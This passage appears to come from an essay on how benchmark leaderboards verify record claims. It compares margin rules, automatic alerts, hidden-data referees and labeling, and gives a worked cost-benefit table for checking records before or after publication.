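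Checking only records puts the effort where errors are most common. A leaderboard on which AI agents compete to solve mathematical problems uses a simple version of this rule. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) explains that an entry can take first place only if it beats the best score by a margin that the organizers set for each problem. The margin is large enough to exclude rounding differences between scoring programs, and improvements lower down the table don't have to meet it. A margin alone would not have stopped the Parameter Golf caches, which improved the score by far more than a margin would require, so most leaderboards would also need someone to read the code. Checking only records also misses other important entries, such as the best score among cheap models, which a company may advertise, or a fifth-placed system that a later team may use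 as its baseline.

Bing's automatic alerts prompt a check when a result is surprising. This works well for absurd results, but it would have missed the small gains from the leak at the end of Parameter Golf. For a buyer, the stakes are a better reason to check, and she can test a product on her own work before signing a large contract. Sculley and colleagues discuss the view that everyone should test this way instead of relying on shared evaluations. They agree that specialized users have no alternative, but fear that if everyone did so, the field would lose its common knowledge of why some models do better than others.

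To appear on the official leaderboard of RoboDojo, a benchmark for robot-control models, a team must run its model through the organizers' online system with three random seeds and pass tests on hidden arrangements of objects. It must also release the trained model, the code and videos of the robot at work. RoboDojo lists results without the released model, code and instructions separately and does not count them as verified (*RoboDojo*, 2026). A non-profit foundation runs the leaderboard, and companies have no part in the official evaluation, even as sponsors.

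Labeling results takes less work than checking all of them and doesn't delay publication, but it works only if the labels are complete and people read them. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that only 61 of 134 entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard named a single model in a usable form. For the other 73, a reader would have trouble even establishing which system earned the score.

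Referees with hidden data offer the strongest protection for the performance claim. On Kaggle, for example, entrants hand over their programs, and Kaggle runs them on a secure machine with no network connection. Companies that sell access to a language model generally don't hand over the model, so a referee has to send the secret questions to the company's computers and trust the company not to keep them. Referees also have to do more than calculate scores. After the validation leaderboard of the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge froze, the organizers removed 177 teams without changing any score, and later restored one. The last version of the leaderboard had 1,458 teams, according to *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026).

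### What one record claim is worth checking for

Suppose Team D announces its record and ten other groups start building on it. Each assigns one researcher, who costs $150 an hour. If the record is false, they all find out after four weeks and throw the work away. The loss is

10 × 160 hours × $150 = $240,000.

Suppose also that one record in 20 is false, which is a cautious figure because most of the entries above 94% in the invented contest were faulty. A check takes a week, catches half of the false records and costs $1,300, which covers one expert day at the same hourly rate and $100 of reruns and automated review.

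The leaderboard could hold the result back until the check is finished. On average this would save

0.05 × 0.5 × $240,000 = $6,000.

But verifying a result first would also delay ten groups by a week, and the result is usually sound. The groups would do other work in the meantime, so suppose the delay costs each of them a tenth of a week's work, or $600, for a total of $6,000.

Alternatively, the leaderboard could publish the score at once, mark it as unverified and run the same check during the first week. If the check finds a fault, the ten groups lose one week instead of four, and the average saving is

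0.05 × 0.5 × $180,000 = $4,500.

| Policy | Average saving | Cost of the check | Cost of the delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Hold the result until someone has checked it | $6,000 | $1,300 | $6,000 | −$1,300 |
| Publish with a mark and check in the first week | $4,500 | $1,300 | $0 | $3,200 |

Holding a result back is best only if a week's delay loses each group less than one hour of work. Publishing it marked as unchecked and then checking it quickly is better than doing nothing if more than about 1.4% of records are false. The choice therefore depends much more on how much work the delay loses than on how much effort the check takes.

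The example assumes that the groups ignore the mark, learn nothing useful from failed work and never look for the fault themselves. It also leaves out the harm of wrongly faulting a sound paper and the losses of buyers who act on a false score. If those buyers could lose much more than the researchers, it is better to hold the result back. This would usually be the case for a safety test, where one wrong release could do more harm than any delay.

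For an ordinary paper, the $1,300 check costs far more than it saves. If one person spends two days on the paper, a false result wastes $2,400, and the check saves an average of $60. An automated review costs much less, at the $1.26 per paper that Li and colleagues paid. If it catches 30% of false papers and flags 16% of sound ones, the rates Dong measured on short functions, it saves an average of $36. But it also flags about one paper in six, and having a person spend an hour on each flagged paper adds about $25 per paper reviewed. The review barely pays for itself, and nearly all of its cost is the time people spend on false alarms.

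Even for the record claim, nobody has a strong reason to pay for a check alone. A check costs $1,300, and each of the ten groups can expect to save only $450 from it, although their combined expected savings are $4,500. They could split the bill, but someone would have to organize that before the work began. Charging Team D would be simpler, but such a fee would keep out some of the students and small laboratories that benefit most from open entry.
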